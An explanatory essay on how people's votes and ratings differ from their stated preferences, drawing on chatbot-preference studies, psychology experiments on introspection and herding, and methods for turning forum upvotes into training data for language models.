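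People's explanations therefore refer to real differences between the responses, but this doesn't show that people know why they chose as they did. An active feature marks a difference between two responses, whether or not it affected the decision. An annotator could pick a response because it was longer, then look for a reason and mention its practical tips, and the explanation would still count as a match.

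The other 39.6 per cent don't prove that users lack self-knowledge either, because many explanations were brief or vague, and four features can't describe every difference between two texts.

### Reversing the unsafe votes

Movva and colleagues also trained a small reward model on Arena's data to see how the votes against refusals would affect it. The model scored 8.9 per cent on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25 per cent, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses.

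The researchers then swapped the winner and the loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2 per cent on safety, and its performance on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, did not measurably change. The same kind of swap moved 16 of 30 chatbots in Arena's ranking by at least 50 points, roughly the difference between winning 50 and 57 per cent of votes against the same rival.

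The experiment shows that a small share of votes can cause much of the damage, and that developers can find those votes. But the researchers replaced the voters' judgement with their own, and nobody asked the voters whether they agreed, so the experiment doesn't show what the voters would have endorsed on reflection.

### The same people's priorities and ratings

PRISM allows a more direct test, because 1,396 of its participants went on to talk to chatbots, usually in six conversations each. Up to four models answered a participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Afterwards they rated their favourite answer on qualities such as factuality, and rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

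Kirk and colleagues found that the priorities people stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave. For matching qualities, the correlations ran from 0.15 for factuality to 0.30 for safety, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers suggest several explanations, including that people may find it hard to state preferences without an example in front of them, and that they may care about safety but never have a conversation in which it comes up. Both measures rely on what people said, so the comparison doesn't yet test whether their choices match their stated priorities.

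Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) ran that test in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using 29,347 of the ratings. They compared only answers to the same message, so that differences between people and topics couldn't distort the results. They devised simple measures that software could calculate from the text, one for each of seven qualities in the survey. They also measured five things the survey left out, including length, formatting and refusals.

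Length had the strongest effect on scores, even though PRISM had told its models to stay under 50 words. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher out of 100. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93. Refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" lowered scores by 2.14 points, while words of caution made almost no difference.

The researchers then let the effect of each quality vary with the person's stated priority:

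effect of quality k on person i's rating = β_k + γ_k × S_ik

Here β_k is the average effect of quality k, and S_ik is how important person i said that quality was relative to the other six. If γ_k is zero for factuality, people who put factuality first reward factual-looking text no more than anyone else. Across the seven qualities, γ averaged 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

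The text measures were part of the problem. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalised words, so an answer full of invented dates would score well. Its scores had almost no relation to how factual participants thought an answer was.

Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how factual, creative or safe other participants had found the model that wrote the answer. With both measures in the same analysis, γ averaged 0.85 for other people's perceptions and 0.00 for the text measures. The effect disappeared when the researchers mismatched priorities and qualities, for example by pairing one person's wish for safety with a model's reputation for another quality.

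People's stated priorities therefore show up only weakly in their ratings. The effect is less than one point per standard deviation, while ratings within a typical conversation spanned 52 points. The perception measure also averages many people's opinions, so it is less noisy than a measure of one text. Models that seemed good at one thing usually seemed good at the others.

A model trained on everyone's ratings correctly predicted which of two answers a new person would rate higher 65.8 per cent of the time. Adding that person's survey answers about their priorities brought no detectable improvement. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers more than 100,000 comparisons, reports that prediction accuracy levels off at a similar 66 per cent. These results may partly reflect how few conversations each person had. Chen and colleagues found signs that people differ consistently in how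 much they reward length, but six conversations were too few to measure any one person's taste reliably.

Participants' specific requests predicted their choices better than their general priorities did. After each conversation, participants wrote comments about what they would change. Those who asked for shorter answers favoured long answers less in later conversations, and those who asked for longer answers favoured them more. The researchers' software detected requests for shorter answers from only 7 per cent of participants, but it missed most indirect requests.

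Few other studies compare what people say they want with what the same people choose. Chen and colleagues cite one on creative writing, LiteraryTaste, in which 60 readers each described their tastes and then picked the text they preferred from each of 100 pairs. Their descriptions were of limited use in modelling their choices.

### Do people choose the truthful answers they ask for?

Truthfulness is the most common request, but none of these tests measured whether people chose the more accurate answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked at a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

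Those users may not have noticed the errors, because most were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. A reader who can't check an answer has to judge it by its appearance. PRISM participants thought longer answers were more factual, and *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that assertive wording affects how many factual errors people perceive. A user could therefore sincerely want accurate answers and still prefer a long, confident one that is wrong.

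### The same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked whether people's stated wishes had changed since 2023, which would make the old survey a poor guide to new choices. In September 2025 they invited 530 of the original participants back and showed them their own instructions from 2023. Most now used chatbots more often, but 92 per cent agreed that the instructions still reflected their preferences.

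The participants then compared four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic version of Llama. The researchers had trained the second on all the PRISM ratings together, and the third on the same ratings with an adjustment for each person. The fourth was a Llama model given a written description of the user. For half the participants, this description contained only demographic details, and for the rest it also summarised their stated wishes and past conversations.

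| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, adjusted for the person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% |

Training on past ratings helped, but most of the benefit came from other people's ratings rather than the participant's own. A model given a description of the user did worse than a generic model given no information about them. Length explains much of that result. The model with the description gave the shortest answers, and once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, it no longer did reliably worse than the generic model in participants' rankings. An extra 100 characters would raise an answer's chance of being the favourite from 25 to about 34 per cent. Participants also gave higher ratings to specific answers and, to a lesser extent, to flattering ones.

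The follow-up also recorded which model people wrote to first and how much they typed to each. These signals matched people's explicit judgements of the top model only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent by chance. By contrast, the model people rated highest was also the one they would pay most for in 72 per cent of cases. A user may type more to a chatbot because they enjoy the conversation, or because it keeps misunderstanding them.

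## Why do people's choices and their words come apart?

People's votes can differ from what they say for at least five reasons. People may not know why they vote as they do, or they may know but not want to say. They may vote on impulse for things they wouldn't defend. A community's rules may leave out a standard because nobody needed to write it down. And a comment's score depends on who saw it and when, as well as on how much readers liked it. Several of these reasons can apply to the same vote, but only some of them imply that the vote shows something the voter values.

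### People may not know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their choices. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

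People also named influences that had no effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby, and some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene. But 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with a theory about what would plausibly cause them. People may say they chose a pair of stockings for its quality rather than its position because position doesn't seem like a plausible reason. These explanations will be right when the real cause is plausible. A Reddit voter might similarly say they upvoted a comment for its sources when its place at the top of the page had more influence.

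In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to test whether people notice when they are explaining a choice they never made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it.

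Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when swaps they later said they had spotted are included. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness". When participants missed a swap, their reasons for "choosing" the wrong face were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some mentioned a feature that only the face in their hand had. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn, so they had kept some trace of why they chose.

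Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. Researchers from the same group later switched samples of jam and tea that shoppers had just tasted or smelled, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. These experiments show that people can sincerely invent a reason for a choice they didn't make, but they don't show how often people do this when explaining their real choices.

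The stocking study has weaknesses too. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study tested the wrong kind of knowledge. A shopper might correctly report how they decided, by comparing the stockings and picking the pair that seemed best, without knowing that its position had caused it to seem best.

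In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) reviewed the wider research and concluded that it hadn't established a large role for unconscious influences. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that Newell and Shanks were right that many studies measured awareness poorly, but had understated the evidence for such influences.

The most direct counter-evidence comes from a more recent study, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), in which people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. The homes varied on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with weights they had estimated from the choices using a statistical model.

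The correlation between the two sets of weights averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.57 in a third study, about films. For the choices about homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44. Participants might have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, so Morris and colleagues paid other people to guess the weights from the same choices. These observers did worse, which suggests that participants knew something their choices alone didn't reveal. But only a third to a half of participants correctly reported their overall method, such as whether they had used particular shortcuts.

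These findings are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing and then gave them a list of the attributes that varied. Stocking buyers had no such list, and position would have seemed an odd attribute to include. People may be good at judging how much they care about reasons they have considered but poor at noticing influences that never occurred to them. This also fits the chatbot annotators whose explanations usually mentioned a real difference between two responses, though perhaps not the one that decided their vote.

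People may also be unable to explain a choice because it draws on skill. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. We can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't say exactly how. An experienced member of a history forum might sense that an answer is unreliable before finding anything wrong with it.

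Whether an unexplained vote shows a real value depends on what caused it. A vote based on tacit knowledge reflects a standard that the voter holds and may apply more precisely than any written rule, but we learn little about a comment from votes caused by its position. Voters can't easily tell what caused their vote, because prejudice can also feel like expertise. An outside check would help, such as asking historians whether the answers that experienced members distrust contain more errors.

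### People may hide what they think

Some people know what they prefer but say something else because they feel social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used it to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many citizens disliked their governments but pretended to support them, so each underestimated how many others felt the same way. As the first protests grew, joining them became safer, and people who had kept quiet began to speak.

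Survey researchers study a milder form, social desirability bias, which is the tendency to give answers that make you look good. In US surveys, more people say they voted than official records show. Privacy reduces this bias. In an experiment reported in 2008, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau asked University of Maryland graduates about matters such as poor grades and checked their answers against university records. Graduates admitted more, and answered more accurately, in an online questionnaire than to a telephone interviewer.

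A vote on Reddit is similarly private, because other members can't see who cast it. Someone in a party's forum might praise its leader in every comment but upvote criticism of the leader. In that case, they would be more candid in their votes than in their comments. Where a platform displays people's votes, they may be as guarded when they vote as when they comment. In June 2024, the social network X stopped showing users which posts other people had liked, partly because some users were avoiding liking edgy posts to protect their image.

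Kuran's historical evidence is hard to test. Nobody could measure what citizens privately thought before 1989, and once a government had fallen, people had good reason to exaggerate how much they had always opposed it. The explanation also applies only when people have a preference they want to hide. It could explain the gap between what people say about pornography and what they click on, but it is less likely to explain a similar gap for bulleted lists, since few people would be ashamed to tell a survey that they like them.

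A candid vote shows a real preference, though perhaps not one the voter endorses. Privacy protects people from pressure to conform, but it also removes pressure to be fair. Someone might anonymously downvote every post by a person they dislike, but stop if they had to give a reason. In that case, the value they profess in public may be the one they endorse, even though they don't live up to it.

### People may vote on impulse

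People can also choose things they don't want because they are choosing quickly. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied this with prejudice, which tends to be stronger in snap decisions than in careful ones. They describe a click with a formula like this:

P(click) = sigmoid(u × (1 − b × g))

Here u is how much the user would value a post, and g is 1 if someone outside the user's group wrote it and 0 otherwise. The bias, b, is larger when people choose quickly. If u is 1, the user clicks on a post from their own group 73 per cent of the time. They click on an equally valuable post from another group 69 per cent of the time if b is 0.2, and 62 per cent if b is 0.5. A system that uses only clicks would rate the second post as less valuable to the user.

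To test the idea, the researchers asked 981 people to pick films from a list of recommendations. They randomly assigned the recommenders names that suggested their race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

Participants who weren't rushed chose films recommended by members of their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than other films. For rushed participants the gap was 3.1 points, compared with a rate of about 18 per cent for films recommended by outsiders. But this pattern didn't appear in people's choices in a second experiment with 753 white men. The gap was 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 with it, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. In 2025 Agan and colleagues registered a larger follow-up with two runs of 1,600 people, one of which would give rushed participants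 only a minute.

Agan and colleagues also trained ranking algorithms on the choices. In both experiments, the algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured the participant's own group more. In the second experiment, it ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher than others, compared with 1.9 places for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. An algorithm averages over many similar choices, so it can pick up a pattern that is hard to detect in the choices themselves.

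The researchers then looked for the same pattern on Facebook. They asked 662 US users to share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see each of the first posts in their News Feed. Among posts that a user rated the same, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than those by other friends. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. They detected no such difference in either country in "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends. In a separate survey, users said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

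For 104 of the US users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts that each had reacted to or commented on:

| Posts | Share from the user's own group |
|---|---|
| Ten that users rated highest | 44.7% |
| First ten that Facebook showed | 50.5% |
| Last ten that users reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

Agan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the feed learned from quick reactions that users wouldn't endorse. However, the feed had already shown people more posts from their own group, which would raise the last figure even if they reacted without bias. News Feed and People You May Know also differ in ways other than speed, and the researchers couldn't see how either algorithm works.

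Preference falsification could also explain part of the gap. A white user might give a Black friend's post a generous rating to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers think this is unlikely, because they never told participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people they asked guessed it.

A vote cast on an impulse that the voter rejects doesn't show a preference they endorse. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe the mistake of predicting clicks in the hope of identifying preferences, when people can click mindlessly. But people can also endorse choices they make quickly. A moderator who has read thousands of spam posts may correctly recognise another in a second. Slower actions aren't always deliberate, either. In a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 US Facebook users, reported in *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri,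 Levy and Trachtman (2026) found that people chose which news sources to follow largely passively.

### Rules may leave out what nobody needs to say

Rules and votes can also differ without conflicting, because they serve different purposes. A written rule gives moderators grounds for removing something and warns members of the consequences. A forum needs a rule against harassment because some people harass others, but it doesn't need one asking members to reply in the language of the question if everyone already does.

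People leave out the obvious in conversation too. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that speakers are expected to give as much information as the situation requires and no more. Someone who asks a chatbot for a summary doesn't add that it should be grammatical. If they then choose a grammatical summary over a garbled one, their choice shows an unstated standard that they would have confirmed if asked.

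The rules on Reddit fit this account fairly well. Most of them forbid things, and the votes in the opioid-recovery forums added to the written rules without contradicting them. Forums also add rules when new problems appear. Before chatbots became popular in late 2022, few forums had a reason to require people to write their own posts, and many have since adopted such a rule. Members may always have expected people to write their own posts, but nobody had been violating that expectation.

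That explanation is a little too convenient, because it could be used to explain any missing standard. It also doesn't fit readability. If everyone already wrote clearly, readability wouldn't help predict which posts get high scores, but Goyal and colleagues found that it was one of the strongest predictors. Moderators more likely leave it out because it would be hard to enforce.

The people who write the rules are also a small part of the community. If moderators care about sources and most members care about jokes, the rules may reflect what moderators sincerely prefer, while the scores reflect what most members sincerely prefer. Omissions from the rules can't explain why members upvote what a rule forbids. But where the rules don't address something, a vote can show a real value that nobody has rejected.

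### The score may reflect who saw the comment, and when

A vote may also reflect earlier votes, which the explanations so far have not considered. Voters can see how others have voted, and earlier votes affect which comments they see. A high score could therefore mean that a comment was good or that it happened to get favourable votes early on. Researchers can separate these two effects only by assigning early votes at random.

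In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) report a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave some new comments an upvote, gave others a downvote and left the rest alone. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments. An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25 per cent on average, an effect researchers call herding.

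An artificial downvote had no lasting effect on average. It attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting it, and the two cancelled out. Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

At least part of the early upvote's effect came from people changing their opinion, rather than from the upvote attracting people who upvote everything. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team checked this by following the same users over time. The extra votes brought more people to a comment, but the researchers found little sign that they brought a different kind of voter. The share of votes that were upvotes also changed within the groups they studied.

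The site in that experiment ordered comments by time alone, so an extra vote couldn't move a comment up the page, as it can on Reddit. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. They added one random vote to each treated post or comment within an hour after it appeared, then checked its score four days later and subtracted their own vote.

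| Random vote | Effect on posts' final scores | Effect on comments' final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +11.0% | No reliable change in the average |
| Downvote | −5.2% | −37.4% |

Downvotes did lasting damage on Reddit, especially to comments. This may be because a downvoted comment moves down the page, where fewer people see it and can correct the vote. Reddit also showed only the top 200 comments by default, so many readers of a busy thread would never reach a downvoted one. The averages need some caution because a few extremely popular items strongly influence them.

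Herding gives another example of people misjudging their own reasons. Glenski and Weninger describe a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on theirs. The experiments suggest otherwise, at least on average.

Position and timing can make a raw score rank two comments wrongly even if nobody follows the crowd. Suppose 1,000 readers see a joke and 5 per cent of them upvote it, while 200 readers see a sourced answer and 15 per cent upvote it. If nobody downvotes either:

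- joke: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50
- sourced answer: 200 × 0.15 = 30

The joke wins by 20 points, although the sourced answer got three times as many upvotes per reader. If 1,000 similar readers had seen the answer, it would have scored about 150.

Dividing upvotes by readers corrects for the size of the audience, but not for who was in it. The 200 people who scrolled down to the sourced answer may have been unusually keen on history, so a wider audience might have upvoted it less. An experimenter could deal with this by showing each reader the comments in a random order. Small audiences also make the rate unreliable. Three upvotes from 20 readers is also 15 per cent, but one reader changing their mind would move it by five points. Outside researchers usually can't calculate the rate, because Reddit doesn't publish how many people read each comment.

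Readers may also vote on something other than quality. They may upvote an answer because they recognise and trust its author, which is sensible if they can't check the answer themselves but gives unknown authors less credit for the same work. Or they may upvote a comment because they agree with it. The discussion site LessWrong gives each comment two sets of arrows, one for overall approval and one for agreement, so a reader can upvote a well-argued comment and still record that they think it is wrong. Reddit has only one set of arrows, so the same reader can't record both judgements.

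Scores still carry some information about quality. In the Music Lab experiments, Matthew Salganik, Duncan Watts and colleagues let people download songs either with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. Haldar recounts in *The difference between a herd and a crowd* that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. The 11 per cent boost from a single vote wouldn't turn a score of 15 into 400, although a run of early votes and a place at the top could have a much larger effect.

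An upvote may show that someone liked a comment, but the total score is weak evidence of whether the community prefers that comment to another, because comments can have different readers and different starting conditions.

### Which observations would tell the explanations apart?

No single test could separate all five explanations, but each predicts that a different change would narrow the gap between what people choose and what they say, or show where it comes from.

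| What researchers could do | Result to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Vary one feature of a comment at random, then privately ask voters for their reasons | The feature changes their votes, but they don't mention it | They don't know their reasons |
| Ask some members what they value in public and others anonymously | The anonymous answers are closer to the votes | They hide what they think |
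| Show people their votes the next day and let them revise them | They withdraw many of them | They voted on impulse |
| Ask members what they expect that the rules don't mention | They easily name the standard | The rules left out something obvious |
| Hide scores and shuffle the order of comments | Different comments win | The score reflected exposure or herding |

The tests work best when the same people write the words and cast the votes, because otherwise a gap between the two could just reflect differences between groups. Researchers would also need to compare the answers, because a member with tacit knowledge and a member whose rules omit the obvious might both agree with an unwritten standard once someone describes it, but only the second could easily have named it beforehand.

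People asked to revise their votes may withdraw an embarrassing one just because a researcher is watching. Letting them revise anonymously would help separate impulse from concealment. So would comparing quick behaviour, such as pausing on a post, with slower behaviour that is equally private, such as saving the post to read later.

In the forum where the joke about Caesar beat the sourced answer by 400 to 15, the easiest explanation to test is the order of the comments. If the answer wins when readers see both in random order with the scores hidden, the original result was mostly luck and timing. If the joke still wins, members could review their votes the next day. Those who keep their votes for the joke, and say anonymously that they come to the forum to laugh, have a real preference for jokes that the rules don't mention.

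## How are upvotes turned into training data?

The simplest method is to pick two replies to a forum post and label the one with the higher score as preferred. This produces a preference pair without paying anyone to compare them, but the label also reflects everything else that affected the score. In the thread about Rome, the joke with 400 upvotes would count as a better reply than the sourced answer with 15, even though the joke was posted first. Researchers have since tried to remove the effect of timing, to train for particular communities, and to combine votes with other human judgements.

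### The first large datasets

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used votes to pre-train reward models. Paying people to compare responses is expensive, so they first trained the models on millions of pairs from public websites, and then on a small number of comparisons for the task they cared about. They called the first stage preference model pre-training.

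Most of the pairs came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. The researchers scored each answer with this formula:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with negative votes scored −1. The researchers then sampled two answers with different scores to the same question and treated the higher-scoring one as better.

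The logarithm stops small differences in votes from counting. Answers with 12 and 14 upvotes both score 4, so they can't form a pair. Acceptance raises an answer's score about as much as doubling its votes. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4, the same as an unaccepted one with 15. Each pair records only which answer scored higher, so scores of 9 and 4 count the same as scores of 5 and 4.

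This gave them 5.8 million training pairs. They took another 1.1 million from Reddit, where they labelled the comment with more upvotes as better. To keep the quality up, they used only subreddits they trusted, from r/AskHistorians to r/Showerthoughts. A further 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia, each containing a passage before and after an editor reversed suspected vandalism.

The extra stage helped with tasks that had little to do with forums, such as choosing the better of two summaries or judging moral scenarios. It helped most with only 500 comparisons for the new task, and less with 5,000. Models with fewer than about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, didn't seem to benefit.

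It is less clear that the benefit came from the voters' preferences. The Wikipedia pairs also helped, although they involve no votes. Models that learned only to predict the winner of each pair transferred poorly, and did better when they also learned to imitate the winning text. Askell and colleagues also got better results by training models to label each reply "good" or "bad" separately than by training them to rank the two. The difference was about 5 percentage points with 500 comparisons for the new task. They suspect that models trained on rankings had to unlearn the forum's order before they could learn a new one. Forum votes may therefore have taught the models something general about good and bad text, while the forum's particular tastes made new tasks harder to learn.

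Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tried the same idea on a larger scale. They first trained a separate model on 800,000 pairs from each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question site Quora. The Stack Exchange model predicted which chatbot answers visitors to Arena had preferred with 62.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.2 per cent for the Quora model and 55.1 per cent for the Reddit model. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics section did just as well, at 62.9 per cent. Arena's visitors presumably don't share mathematicians' particular tastes, so this also suggests that the model learned something more general.

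The researchers then trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. As training went on, the models got steadily better at spotting answers that were irrelevant or contained deliberate errors, but not at predicting which answers Arena's visitors or paid annotators liked. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style. With more training, their models relied less on length and formatting, which still influenced Arena's visitors.

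### Correcting for timing

The Reddit labels that Askell and colleagues used did not account for when each comment was posted. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which includes a pair of comments only if the later one got the higher score. The dataset contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits where people ask for help or explanations, including r/askculinary, r/legaladvice and r/askhistorians.

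Suppose someone posts a joke at 10:00 and someone else posts a sourced answer at 10:40:

| Joke's score | Answer's score | What the timing rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15 | Drops the pair |
| 30 | 60 | Keeps the pair, with the answer preferred |

In the first case, the joke may have won because more people had time to see it. In the second, the answer won even though the joke had been up 40 minutes longer, so the extra time can't explain the result. The rule stops a model from learning anything from the thread about Rome, but it doesn't reverse the thread's outcome.

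The rule assumes that the later comment had fewer readers, which isn't always true. Most of a post's readers may arrive hours after it appears, when both comments are already up. If the later comment has moved to the top of the page by then, more people may see it than see the earlier one. The rule also doesn't remove herding, so the Stanford researchers warn that their labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted independently.

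The rule can also introduce a bias. The later comment wins every pair in the dataset, so anything typical of late comments will be associated with winning. If late commenters more often write "as others have said", for example, a reward model could learn to favour that phrase even if readers don't care about it.

No timing rule can show whether the voters were right. According to the dataset's documentation, the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and most comments don't cite anything. Moderators of r/askhistorians expect citations, but that subreddit's 3,541 pairs make up less than 1 per cent of the dataset.

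Reward models trained on the dataset pick the winning comment about 72 per cent of the time. The researchers advise training only on pairs where the winner's score is at least twice the loser's, because in their test on cooking questions this improved accuracy on most pairs even though it left less training data. They also warn that a model trained on one subreddit will do badly on an unrelated one, for example when a model trained on cooking questions has to judge advice about cars. Votes may still teach a model something general about good writing.

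Later projects have reused or extended the dataset. *VPO* (2024) uses the two comments' scores to set how strongly the model should prefer the winner, so a narrow win counts for less than a wide one. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* has more than a million examples and adds data from Stack Exchange. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains on four subreddits from the original dataset.

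### Training for a particular community

If a developer pools votes from many subreddits, opposing preferences can cancel out. A reply about immigration that does well in r/Conservative may do badly in a liberal forum, and a model trained on both may learn to write bland replies.

Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *COMPO* by putting the subreddit's name in front of each question to tell the model which community had voted. They trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, first to imitate preferred comments and then on preference pairs through DPO. The model had to learn each community's preferences from the votes, because the name doesn't describe them.

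The researchers collected 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits. They followed the timing rule and kept only pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score. They also dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other, which limits how much a model can gain by favouring length.

To test the idea, they trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name. They also had GPT-4 judge which of two replies would get more upvotes in the subreddit, one from a model trained with names and the other from a model trained on the same pairs without names.

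| Subject | Training pairs | Reward model's accuracy without names | Accuracy with names | Generated replies: wins for the model with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28,645 | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% |
| Politics | 242,485 | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% |
| Finance | 232,306 | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% |
| Science | 160,854 | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Gender and sexuality | 706,981 | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% |

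Subreddit names barely helped the reward models, but they helped more with writing replies. The model had learned to distinguish between communities. When the researchers gave it the name of a random subreddit on the same subject, its replies won only 41 to 48 per cent of the time against replies written with the right name. Names made little difference to models trained only to imitate popular comments, except in history, so most of the benefit required training on losing comments as well as winning ones.

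People also preferred the replies written with names, by 46.5 to 37.1 per cent, with the rest tied. The gap was widest in r/Conservative, at 50.6 to 27.6 per cent. But few of the judges were regular members. Kumar and colleagues recruited people who resembled each community, and 42 per cent of them were new to the subreddit and spent 5 to 10 minutes browsing it beforehand. The judges were guessing what members would upvote, and they agreed with one another only modestly. At least one judge marked an average of 14 per cent of the replies written with names as gibberish or repetitive, and 19 per cent of the others.

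### Adding human judgements to votes

Members' votes may be a poor guide when the person who needs help isn't the one voting. Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *LLUMI*, where they trained a model to draft replies for r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people in crisis. They intended the model as a writing aid for members who want to help.

They started with more than 310,000 pairs of posts and comments and trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in three stages:

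1. The model learned to imitate 42,503 well-scored comments, with at most three from each post.
2. It learned from 4,390 preference pairs. Some set a comment in the top 2 per cent by score against one in the bottom 15 per cent, with a gap of at least 15 points. Others set a popular comment against a reply the model had written itself.
3. It learned from another 675 pairs based on ratings by paid participants, who judged replies on readability, empathy, connection, practical help and safety.

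After the second stage, participants rated the model's replies 4.36 out of 5 for empathy on average, compared with 2.93 for the original comments by Reddit users and 4.27 for GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

Kim and colleagues conclude that votes work best when combined with direct human ratings. The third stage most clearly improved practical help, where the model went from 0.35 points behind GPT-5-nano to 0.08 behind. Its lead on empathy stayed about the same, and it fell slightly further behind on safety. The comparison is rough because the two rounds of ratings used different posts.

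How much the votes contributed is also unclear, because participants never rated replies from Mistral without the vote training. The finished model didn't write much like the community. Software that scores formality from 0 to 1 gave its replies 0.98, compared with 0.53 for members' comments. The researchers acknowledge that upvotes may reflect "what feels good to bystanders" rather than what helps the person in distress. Their paid raters were bystanders too, so a better test would ask the people who wrote the posts.

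### Training on the replies alone

Some communities don't produce useful votes, and asking members of an eating-disorder forum to rate distressing replies could harm them. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) tried to do without votes or ratings. Their method assumes that the replies a community accepts, by leaving them up and engaging with them, resemble one another. It treats a new reply as better the more it resembles the accepted ones.

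The method has four steps:

1. Software turns every post and accepted reply into an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together.
2. For a new post, the software finds the most similar earlier posts (150 in the main tests) and collects their replies.
3. It measures how densely those replies are packed around each candidate reply.
4. It marks the candidate in the denser area as preferred, and trains a language model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

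The density of a candidate x is the average of its closeness to each of the n collected replies:

density(x) = (1/n) × Σ exp(−dⱼ² / 2σ²)

Here dⱼ is the distance from x to reply j, and σ sets how quickly a reply's contribution to the density falls with distance. Suppose σ is 1 and there are three earlier replies. A candidate at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 has a density of about 0.70, while one at distances of 2, 2 and 3 has a density of about 0.09. The method would mark the first candidate as preferred, even though no one had compared the two.

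Comparing replies only with other replies to similar posts matters because a short, sympathetic message may be normal under a post about a relapse but strange under a question about medication.

The researchers used seven subreddits from the Stanford dataset to test whether density matches what members like. They hid the votes, measured the density of each comment in a pair, and checked how often the denser one had more votes. They compared the result with that of a reward model trained on the votes.

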